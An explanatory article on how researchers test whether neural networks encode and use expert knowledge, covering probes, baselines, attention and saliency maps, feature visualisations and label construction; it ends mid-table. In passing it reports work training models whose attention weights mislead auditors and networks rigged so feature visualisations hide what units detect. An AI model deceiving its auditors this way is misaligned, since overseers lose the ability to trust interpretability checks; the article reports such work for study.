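# Measuring how well a neural network uses domain knowledge in its internal representation

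## What it means for a network to use domain knowledge

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. Training adjusts its weights, a large set of numbers, until its outputs match the examples well. Nobody writes the rules of the field into it. A network that has learned to play chess or predict where a planet will be next week may use concepts that a grandmaster or an astronomer would recognise, or it may produce the same answers in some other way. To tell which, researchers compare what experts in the field hold true with the numbers the network computes between input and output.

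One of the first thorough attempts to look for domain knowledge inside a network studied chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) examined whether human chess concepts could nonetheless be found inside it. Many could, but this result needs careful interpretation.

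### Layers, activations and directions

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, applies a simple nonlinear step (such as replacing negative values with zero) and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers in these lists are called activations. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations change with every input. A layer's activations for a given input are the network's representation of that input at that layer. AlphaZero takes in the board as a stack of 8×8 grids that mark where each kind of piece stands. It processes this input through 20 layers of 16,384 activations each, then outputs an estimate of the game's result and a probability for every move.

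A list of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper. A list of 16,384 numbers is a point in a space of 16,384 dimensions, and the same geometry applies. If positions with some feature lie further along a certain line in that space than positions without it, the arrow along that line is a concept direction. The distance of a point along the arrow, which is the dot product of the activations with the arrow, measures how strongly the feature is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, treats the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. Single activations are usually less useful for identifying concepts, because one activation often responds to several unrelated concepts.

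Most current language models, and many scientific ones, are transformers. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (pieces of words, amino acids, coordinates of a planet) and keeps one list of activations for each position in the sequence. Its layers add to this list and do not replace it. If h is the list that enters a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

h′ = h + attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

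The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately, while attention carries information between positions. The residual stream is the running total of the input's initial encoding and everything the layers so far have added. Information can therefore stay in the stream for many layers even if no later component reads it.

Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. In each head, every position produces a query vector and a key vector. The head takes the dot product of one position's query with every position's key, divides by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, and converts the results into positive numbers that sum to 1, called attention weights. These weights show which positions a head draws information from, but they are not enough to show what knowledge the network uses.

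### Four forms of domain knowledge

In *A review of some techniques for inclusion of domain-knowledge*, Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues (2022) found no accepted definition of domain knowledge in the literature beyond "information about the problem", which can mean anything from rules of thumb to probability distributions. Measurement needs a narrower definition, so here domain knowledge means what experts in a field hold true about it, stated independently of the network. It must be stated independently because a statement derived from the network would agree with the network even if the statement were false.

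Such knowledge commonly takes four forms. A *concept* is something an observer can mark as present, absent or present to some degree in each example, such as a pin in chess, where a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it. A *quantity* has a value on a scale, like the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's formula gives as G·m₁·m₂/r² for two masses at distance r. A *relation* connects concepts. For example, an ontology of diseases records that viral pneumonia is a kind of pneumonia, which is a kind of lung disease. A *law* constrains quantities in every case. Conservation of energy, for example, keeps the sum of a planet's kinetic and potential energy constant throughout its orbit, so the planet speeds up as it nears the sun.

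Recognising which field a question belongs to is a weaker achievement than any of these. *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2025) found that the activations of four language models separate questions on mathematics, biomedicine, law and the humanities. This is good evidence that the models encode a question's topic, but a model could classify a question about kidney failure as medicine without representing anything about kidneys correctly.

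### Five questions

Someone who says that a network "knows about" pins may mean any of five things.

A network encodes a concept if one can predict the concept from the network's representation better than from suitable baselines. The usual tool is a probe, a small model that learns to predict the concept from the activations while the network stays frozen. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives a simple example in which a probe learns to guess whether the input was in English or French from the first hidden layer of an English–French translation model. If the probe's error settles at a low value, the activations carry that information.

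The baselines are needed because the input already contains the information that a probe finds. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) describes a problem that neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina": a strong enough decoder can find high-level objects in the retina's signals, but this does not mean that the retina recognises objects. No layer can create information about the input. McGrath and colleagues note that a layer can at most make information easier for a limited decoder to extract, so they compared probes on AlphaZero's activations with probes on the raw board.

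*Does the network organise the knowledge as experts do?* Experts treat some concepts as closely related, some as nested within others and some as independent. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares networks that all output the same picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where users evolved images by choosing among variants, and the others came from conventional training. Their internal representations differed dramatically. The paper proposes that a network should ideally represent each capability with one unbroken function, without interference between independent capabilities. Conventional training tended to split single capabilities into separate pieces and entangle independent ones.

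A network uses a concept if changing the concept's encoding, and nothing else, changes the output in the way the knowledge predicts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat this as a separate step of inference. They cite a precedent from neuroscience, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object.

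*Does the network apply the knowledge to new cases?* Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits until its predictions reached an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that predictions account for, and 1 is perfect.) They then trained the transformer further on examples of the gravitational force and examined how it extrapolated. The formulas that best fit its force predictions did not resemble Newton's law, and each of five samples of solar systems gave a different formula.

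A concept can have a small effect on a network's answer while most of what the network encodes never reaches the output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered the correct answer from a language model's activations when the model had given a false one. If a model's activations encode a fracture but its written report omits it, a doctor reading the report won't learn of the fracture from it.

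### Scores for a yes-or-no concept

Suppose that a probe examines 1,000 chess positions, 100 of which contain a pin. The counts below are invented.

| | Pin on the board | No pin |
|---|---|---|
| Probe predicts a pin | 80 | 40 |
| Probe predicts no pin | 20 | 860 |

*Precision* is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are right, here 80 of 120, or 0.67. *Recall* is the share of real pins that the probe finds, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.73 and is low if either is low. Accuracy is higher, at 94%, but a probe that always predicts "no pin" would get 90%.

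All of these depend on the threshold above which the probe's score counts as a "yes". *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't need a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. If two positions with pins score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the position with a pin scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Because AUROC ignores how common the concept is, it can look excellent for a rare concept even when most of the probe's positive predictions are false, which precision would show.

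### A concept that a network encodes and ignores

The difference between encoding knowledge and using it is easiest to see in a network small enough to compute by hand, such as this invented one that judges chess positions. It receives m, the player's lead in pawns, and p, which is 1 if an opposing piece is pinned and 0 if not. Its single hidden layer has two activations, a = m + p and b = m − p, and its output is (a + b)/2.

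| Lead m | Pin p | a | b | Probe: a − b | Output: (a + b)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A probe that subtracts b from a gets 2 whenever there is a pin and 0 whenever there is none, so its AUROC, precision, recall and F1 are all 1. Adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b in the first row writes a pin into the activations. The hidden layer then matches what a real pin would have produced, but the output is still 1. A chess player would expect a pinned enemy piece to improve the evaluation. In this network it has no effect, because the pin lies along the direction (1, −1) and the output depends only on the activations' component along (1, 1), which is perpendicular to it.

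Both activations respond to the pin, and both affect the output. Setting a to zero would change the answer, but it would also remove part of the information about the material lead, so the change would not be evidence that the network uses the pin. This is why the definition of use includes the words "and nothing else".

Trained networks can also encode information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. For a network of the same design trained on an equal amount of ordinary text, the probe's accuracy was 82.9%. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with.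 When they started from random vectors, accuracy fell to about 63%, whether or not tense had been useful in training. In another test, the task depended only on the first letters of two strings, but a probe could still detect an irrelevant letter that the researchers had placed at random in the data.

A perfect probe score also does not show where in a network a concept matters. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, but the effect of intervening was concentrated around one early layer. Even when a network uses a variable, the probe may find a direction that the network does not use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) traces this to sampling noise, which gives even unused directions a small correlation with the target.

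### What task accuracy leaves open

Task accuracy depends only on a network's outputs, not on how it produces them, so it cannot show whether the network encodes a given concept, how it arranges its concepts, or which of them it uses. A network can score well on familiar kinds of example and still fail to apply a law to a new task, as the orbit model showed. Accuracy cannot settle even the question about output, because a network can answer correctly without using the knowledge in question, or answer wrongly despite having it.

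In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on planetary orbits and varied how many past positions each could see. With two past positions, a probe recovered the gravitational force almost exactly (R² about 0.999) and the geometry of the orbit's ellipse less well (about 0.9). With a hundred, it recovered the ellipse better (about 0.998) than the force (about 0.9). The network that saw a hundred positions made better predictions, so someone looking for Newton's physics who chose the more accurate network would have picked the one that encodes force less well. These probe results show what the networks encode but don't establish whether they use it.

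How much this matters depends on what someone wants from the network. Scientists may hope to learn about their field from it. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes how four of the world's top grandmasters studied chess concepts that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero. A concept that the network encodes but does not use is a poor lead for this kind of learning. Hu and colleagues argue that even a concept the network uses is only a hypothesis about the field until independent evidence supports it.

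In medicine, the concern is whether clinicians can rely on a model. Harrison.Rad 1.5, which drafts radiology reports, was the only system in its developers' comparison to meet the passing standard of a simulated specialist examination. In the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) nevertheless want such a system to supply interpretable evidence and well-calibrated confidence, and no regulator has cleared the model for clinical use. An average examination score is little help to a clinician deciding whether to trust a particular patient's report.

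Auditors can use behavioural tests to confirm that a capability is present but not to verify that it is absent, which Barez and colleagues give as one reason to examine a network's internals. Developers have the most practical interest because they can still change the network. When Vafa and colleagues tested models trained on the board game Othello, those whose extrapolations were more consistent with the state of the board also did better when retrained on new tasks that depended on the board.

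## Why attention maps and feature pictures are not measurements

Researchers who want to show that a network uses an expert's concepts often start with a picture of an input, such as a chest X-ray or a protein, that marks the parts the network seems to rely on. An attention map shades each token by the attention weight it receives, and a saliency map shades each pixel by an estimate of its influence on the output. To illustrate a single unit or feature, researchers show the inputs that activate it most strongly. They then point out that an expert would have looked in the same place.

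*BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020) shows such a picture for HIV-1 protease, an enzyme the virus needs to replicate. Lines of attention from one head of a protein model converge on a position where protease-inhibitor drugs bind. The picture is striking because the model learned only from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. But the researchers picked this head from the model's 144 because it agreed with known binding sites, and among that many heads, some would line up with a binding site by chance.

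An attention map or feature picture on its own gives no score for how closely it agrees with an expert's marks, and no baseline for the agreement that chance or an untrained network would produce. The researcher picks the examples rather than sampling them at random, so a reader can't tell how often the agreement holds. The claim also can't fail, because if the map highlights something odd, the researcher can call it a subtle cue or choose another example.

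### The dispute over attention

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested the common assumption that the words with the highest attention weights are responsible for a network's output. It mainly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and produce a vector h for each position. An attention layer gives each position a weight α, and the output depends on the weighted average of the vectors. The tasks included judging film reviews and finding diabetes in hospital discharge summaries.

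For each text, "Attention is not Explanation" shuffled the attention weights 100 times while keeping the vectors they multiply fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the network put much of its weight on "waste", yet shuffling changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The paper also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while barely changing the output. For the same review, it found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and gave essentially the same prediction. Such weights existed for many texts in most of the datasets. The diabetes dataset was an exception. A few words are strong evidence of the disease, and moving attention away from them did change the predictions for diabetic patients.

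Jain and Wallace also compared attention with gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a word's input changes slightly. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings match and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the classification tasks. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, it rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. They suspected that the recurrent encoder caused the low agreement, since its vector at "waste" also contains information about the surrounding words. The attention weight on a position is therefore not a weight on that word alone. Transformers have the same problem, because each layer mixes information between positions.

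Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them, so no trained network had produced the alternatives. They had also searched for alternatives separately for each text, and with a film review of 179 words, many sets of weights can produce the same single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

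They also checked whether the tasks needed attention at all by giving every word equal weight. F1 on one set of news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so shuffling the weights there could have had little effect. On the diabetes task, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

To test whether the learned attention weights carried useful information, they gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. They did the same with weights from an adversary, a complete network trained to imitate the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. The table gives the simpler network's F1 with each set of weights.

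| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentences (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks, while the adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on two. So the learned weights carry information about which words matter for the task. On anaemia, however, the adversary's weights were just as good as the originals, which made two quite different maps equally plausible as the explanation.

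The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Attention is not arbitrary, but a map doesn't establish why a network gave a particular answer. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) went further by training models whose own attention weights could mislead an auditor, so the complaint about detached weights doesn't apply. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined language models that were told not to use a certain word. In cases where the word was otherwise very likely, it received a 0.011 share of attention when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when the model complied, so looking at the map would not distinguish failure from success.

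### Saliency maps of untrained networks

A saliency map for a trained network should differ from one for a network that has learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests of this for image classifiers. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

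Plain gradients passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed even after the researchers randomised every layer. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects and needs no training. A bird's outline is a plausible basis for classifying it as a bird, so a viewer could easily mistake such a map for evidence of learning.

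Looking at the maps was a poor way to spot the problem. In maps made with integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the rank correlation between the old and new maps, counting positive and negative influence separately, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. Adebayo and colleagues note that if an explanation stays the same when diagnoses are randomly reassigned to CT scans, it cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

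*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object in trained networks, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. A fair test therefore needs images containing other objects that a map could plausibly but wrongly highlight. The weight test remains in use, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), and a map that fails it is still suspect. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights, not that the network uses an expert's concept.

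### Pictures of what a unit detects

A feature visualisation is an image that an optimiser builds, usually starting from noise, to make one unit of a network as active as possible. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which these images don't show what the units detect. For example, the image for a unit could be full of feathers even though the unit doesn't detect feathers.

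Researchers took one unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to donuts, and added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the optimiser's artificial images. A circuit of six units then passes on the feather signal for photographs and the donut signal for artificial images. The final unit responds to feathers in ordinary use, but its visualisation shows a donut. When they did this to the entire last layer of an image classifier, its accuracy fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. With another method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a different network produce nearly identical visualisations without reducing accuracy.

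Few people will tamper with their own protein model in this way, so a test on an unaltered classifier matters more. Geirhos and colleagues compared a classifier's activations for photographs of a class with its activations for the visualisation of that class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored near 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the later layers. In the earlier layers, the network processed the visualisation for "cat" about as differently from photographs of cats as it processes photographs of flowers or pizza.

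There is also a mathematical limit on how well feature pictures can predict a unit's response to other images. Suppose the unit's activation lies between 0 and 1, and the optimiser has found the exact images that produce 0 and 1. Guessing 0.5 for every other image is never wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because another unit can share the same two extreme images and respond quite differently to the rest. This is a worst case, and a particular unit may be much more predictable, but the pictures can't show whether it is.

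Showing real inputs instead of artificial ones avoids some of these problems, but it still shows only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. A unit whose ten strongest inputs are all chess positions with a pin may also respond, less strongly, to hundreds of positions without one, and it may not respond to most pins. The top ten therefore provide little evidence of the unit's precision at a lower threshold and none of its recall.

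### Good descriptions of random features

Scoring a feature's description is better than judging it by eye, but the score also needs a baseline. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, can produce tens of thousands of features, so researchers often have a language model describe each feature from the inputs that activate it most. They then test whether a language model can use the description to tell tokens that activate the feature from tokens that don't, and report the result as an AUROC.

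Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on language models that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text for both the trained and the randomised models, and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. The curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped for the largest model, and the gap was larger for smaller models. The scores came close to chance only in a further control, in which the same token received a new random vector each time it appeared.

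The likely reason is that a random network still turns the same word into a similar vector each time, so the autoencoder can find a feature for that word. One feature from an untrained model was active on "papers", and the language model correctly described it as a feature for that word. An untrained protein model could presumably yield an equally clear feature for a single amino acid.

A different measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation spreads across different tokens, using an entropy that is 0 if the feature responds to only one token. The entropy rose with depth in trained models, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. So the trained models did have more abstract features, which the average description score didn't reflect. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on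 chess, in which sparse autoencoders recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. A random model doesn't always do as well as a trained one, but researchers can't know whether it will without running the comparison.

### Attention between genes

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in roughly 30 million single cells each. Some researchers have interpreted strong attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined this interpretation in 37 analyses with 153 statistical tests.

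The main test used experiments that had turned down one gene at a time and recorded which other genes changed their activity. If attention reflects regulation, the genes that changed should receive higher attention scores than those that didn't. They did, with an AUROC of 0.704 for Geneformer. That is above the usual baseline of 0.5, but plain correlation between the genes' activity levels reached 0.703, and three properties of the target gene alone reached between 0.81 and 0.88.

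The best of these was variance, meaning how much a gene's activity differs from cell to cell. Ranking genes by variance gives the same list whichever gene the experimenters turned down, so the ranking contains no information about which genes regulate which. Variance works because some genes change easily in response to almost anything. A model that combined the three properties reached 0.895, and adding attention lowered this by 0.0004. In a second cell type, attention scored clearly higher than correlation (0.747 against 0.658), but variance alone reached 0.866, and adding attention again made almost no difference.

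Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well they recovered known regulatory pairs, and switched off the best ones. Switching off the top 50 did not significantly change the AUROC, which was 0.701, while switching off 20 random heads lowered it slightly but significantly, to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that the supposedly regulatory heads make no causal contribution to predicting what happens when a gene is turned down.

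This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The AUROC is computed from the model's attention scores, not its output, and the baseline of 0.704 is for layer 13. If the scores after ablation also came from layer 13, switching off heads in later layers could not have affected them, and the late layers are the ones that best recover known regulation. A random selection of heads would also include some from early layers, which could affect the scores. Switching off the top-ranked heads did disturb the model's output 23 times as much as switching off the same number of random ones, but it is still unclear whether Geneformer uses those heads for anything regulatory.

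The comparison with simple baselines is enough to undermine the usual reading of the maps, and it doesn't depend on the ablations. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study had no positive control, meaning a known case of regulation that the procedure was shown to recover. The results also don't mean that the models lack biological knowledge, since *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports more specific effects from switching off single features instead of whole heads.

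### Turning an attention map into a score

Attention can be scored if experts have marked the pairs that matter. Vig and colleagues did this for protein contacts. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and two of them are in contact if they end up within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) of each other despite being at least six positions apart in the chain. For each head, the score is the share of strong attention that connects contacts:

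share = (pairs in contact with α > 0.3) / (all pairs with α > 0.3)

Across 5,000 proteins, the best head in each of five models scored between 44.5% and 63.2%, while 1.3% of all pairs were contacts. Vig and colleagues corrected their significance tests for the number of heads and repeated the analysis with shuffled attention weights. Randomly initialised models could not serve as a control because none of their attention weights exceeded 0.3.

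The following counts, which are invented, show how much depends on the baseline.

| | Pairs | In contact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attention from one head | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| All pairs | 10,000 | 130 | 1.3% |
| Pairs 6 to 12 positions apart | 800 | 80 | 10% |

The head's share is about 35 times the background rate. In a standard test for the difference between two proportions, the gap is about 33 standard errors, far too large to be luck even for the best of 144 heads. The test treats pairs as independent, but pairs from the same protein are not, so the true uncertainty is larger. If all 100 pairs lie 6 to 12 positions apart, where contacts are common, a head that chose pairs at random within that range would score 10%. The advantage would then shrink from 35 times to 4.5 times, which is still impressive but a different claim. Shuffling the weights would not have revealed the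 effect of distance, because it also destroys the head's preference for a certain distance. The head also misses 85 of the 130 contacts, so its recall is only 35%.

One head in Vig and colleagues' smallest model put 49% of its strong attention on binding sites and 64% on sites of chemical modification, against background rates of 4.8% and 0.8%. The same head put 83% of its attention on the amino acid cysteine. It may represent binding sites, or it may respond to cysteine, which could be common at such sites. Comparing its binding-site score with a closer baseline, the rate of binding sites among cysteines, would help to decide between these explanations.

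Even a high score against a strict baseline does not show that the model uses contacts to make its predictions. Vig and colleagues call their analysis "purely associative" for this reason. The information a head passes between two amino acids in contact may be about something other than the contact.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Maps are easy to produce and can give researchers ideas they wouldn't have thought to test. If a saliency map for an X-ray model highlights a hospital's label in the corner of the image, researchers can cover the label and see whether the diagnosis changes. The map can be useful here even if it is unreliable, because covering the label tests the idea. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend feature visualisations for exploration, not confirmation. Vig and colleagues suggest that attention might help biologists find relationships between amino acids that haven't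 been described yet.

The work on protein contacts shows how a pattern in an attention map can become a measurement. In *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, Thorstenson (2026) ranked the heads of several models using just ten proteins with known structures, then used the average attention of the best few heads to predict contacts in other proteins. Thorstenson compared this with an established method that replaces each amino acid in turn with every alternative and records how the model's predictions change elsewhere in the chain. That method needs about 19 runs of the model per amino acid, while reading the attention needs one run per protein.

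Thorstenson's main comparison for the model ESM-2 used 29 proteins that became public after the model's training data cutoff and had no close match in a large sequence database. On these, averaged attention beat the established method by 9 percentage points. But both methods scored 30 to 36 points lower than on an older benchmark, partly because the new proteins were harder and perhaps partly because the models had seen the old ones in training. The contact signal collapsed in two models that read the protein chain in only one direction.

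## Writing the knowledge down so that a network can be scored on it

Thorstenson could rank attention heads only because biologists had already worked out which amino acids touch in ten proteins. Testing any other piece of domain knowledge also requires a set of inputs with correct answers. The answers must come from the field, not the network, and any error in them affects every later score.

### From knowledge to labels

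The easiest source of concept labels is a database that experts already maintain. Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the protein database UniProt, records which stretches of a protein form a binding site, a zinc finger and so on. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) turned these records into a test for the protein model ESM-2. They drew 50,000 proteins at random and labeled every amino acid yes or no for each concept. They used half of the proteins to choose the feature that best matched each concept, and the other half to score that choice. They kept a concept only if the first half contained more than 10 separate stretches of it or more than 1,500 amino acids labeled with it, which left 433 concepts. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later applied the same method to 476 concepts and 30.9 million amino acids.

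A program can compute the labels for concepts that are quantities. McGrath and colleagues used Stockfish 8, a chess engine that evaluates a position by adding up hand-written terms for features such as king safety, mobility and threats, and wrote programs for another 116 concepts. They ran these on positions from 100,000 recorded games. A program applies the same formula to every position, but that formula is only one version of the concept. In 12 of the positions where a probe disagreed most with Stockfish's total score, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange. McGrath and colleagues suggest that Stockfish's formula omits such captures because the engine's search handles them. If so, the probe's apparent errors partly reflect a gap in the labels.

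Relations come from an ontology. The Gene Ontology arranges terms for what genes do, and SNOMED CT covers clinical terms and is listed by Dash and colleagues as a source of relations. The true pairs are the links in the hierarchy ("viral pneumonia is a kind of pneumonia"), plus any that follow from chaining links. The choice of false pairs determines how hard the test is. *Language Model Analysis for Ontology Subsumption Inference* (2023) used random pairs of terms as easy cases and siblings, which share a parent, as hard ones. *Contextual Semantic Embeddings for Ontology Subsumption Prediction* (2022) ranked each true parent in the Gene Ontology against about 45 of its neighbours, so a random ranking would put the right one first about 2% of the time. Ontologies are also incomplete, so some "false" pairs may be true.

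A law may be an equation or a rule. If it is an equation, researchers compute its quantities for every input, such as a planet's kinetic and potential energy at each moment. A simulation can supply quantities that no formula gives. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021) lists simulations, equations, rules and graphs as ways to write knowledge down.

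Researchers break a rule into statements that a program can check. Dash and colleagues give the example of a chemical feature that is 1 if a molecule has three fused benzene rings and 0 otherwise. Medical rules are rarely this exact. *XAI-MeD* (Urooj, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) describes diabetic eye disease through statements about haemorrhages, dilated vessels and other signs. Each statement gets a degree of satisfaction s and a weight w, and the score for the disease is the sum of w·s. This sum loses some of the rule's logic. If a diagnosis requires two signs and a patient clearly has one and clearly lacks the other, equal weights of 0.5 give a score of 0.5, although the patient does not satisfy the rule.

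### Choosing concepts and examples

Experts' concepts are often coarser than what a network encodes. One feature in ESM-2 responds to two particular amino acids in the tyrosine recombinase domain, a section found in certain enzymes. Its precision was perfect, but its recall was only 0.011 because Swiss-Prot labels the whole domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Simon and Zou therefore count a domain as recalled if the feature responds anywhere inside it, which raised the recall to 1.0. Long domains are easier to recall by chance under this rule. A feature that responds to a random 1% of amino acids would respond somewhere in a 300-amino-acid domain about 95% of the time, and only its precision, which Simon and Zou still count per amino acid, would show that it doesn't track the domain.

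Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain, and that explanations with more than 32 concepts were much less useful to people.

The number of examples matters both for training a probe and for scoring it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes to find 148 kinds of object, such as horses, in the activations of an image classifier. They trained each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. Every probe classified all its training images correctly, because there were far more activations than images, so the probes had to be scored on new images. With 200 test images and an accuracy of 81%, the standard error is √(0.81 × 0.19 / 200), or 0.028, so the accuracy for a single object is uncertain by five or six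 percentage points either way. For a protein concept with only 11 domains, a recall near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.15.

The number of training examples needed depends partly on the kind of probe. The ordinary probes that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained kept improving as the training set grew from 10 images of each kind to 250. A simpler method, which subtracts the average activations on images without the object from the average on images with it, was accurate with few images but did not improve with more.

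The choice of inputs can change the result even when the concepts stay the same. Ramaswamy and colleagues got very different explanations of a model from different test sets. When the knowledge is a law, the inputs must vary enough to distinguish it from other candidate laws. If the distance between two planets varies by only 10%, a straight line matches Newton's inverse-square force to within 1%, so a good score would not show which one the network encodes. Familiar inputs can also hide memorisation. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses 240 hand-labelled positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces, which makes memorised openings useless.

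Researchers must also decide whether a label applies to the whole input or to part of it. If a label only says that a photograph contains a car, a probe can score well by detecting roads instead, but it scores worse if the label outlines the car. Outlines take more work, however, and some concepts have no location, such as whether a chess player is in check, which depends on the whole board.

### How label errors limit the score

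Suppose two radiologists each misjudge 10% of X-rays, independently of each other. They will agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the images. A perfect probe would score 90% against either radiologist's labels, because it would be marked wrong on every image the radiologist misjudged. A majority vote of three such radiologists is wrong on only 2.8% of images, so a perfect probe would score about 97% against it. A probe that scores above the ceiling for its labels has probably learned the annotators' habits as well as the concept.

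Experts' labeling errors are rarely independent, since a faint shadow is hard for everyone to label. Agreement between experts therefore makes the labels look more accurate than they are. Having several experts label a sample of the inputs is still worthwhile, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a score of 88% reflects a weakness of the network or of the labels.

Database errors tend to be omissions. Simon and Zou found a feature that responds to the Nudix box, a short protein motif. It was strongly active on one protein where Swiss-Prot didn't label the motif but another database, InterPro, did. If a database records only 90 of 100 real motifs, a feature that finds all 100 gets a precision of 0.90. Checking a sample of the apparent false positives by hand gives an estimate of how many are due to missing labels.

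### Scoring well without the concept

A hypothetical network diagnoses pneumonia, and a probe tests its internal representation for consolidation, a patch of lung filled with fluid. In an invented set of 1,000 X-rays, consolidation appears in 90% of the patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 450 | 50 |
| No consolidation | 50 | 450 |

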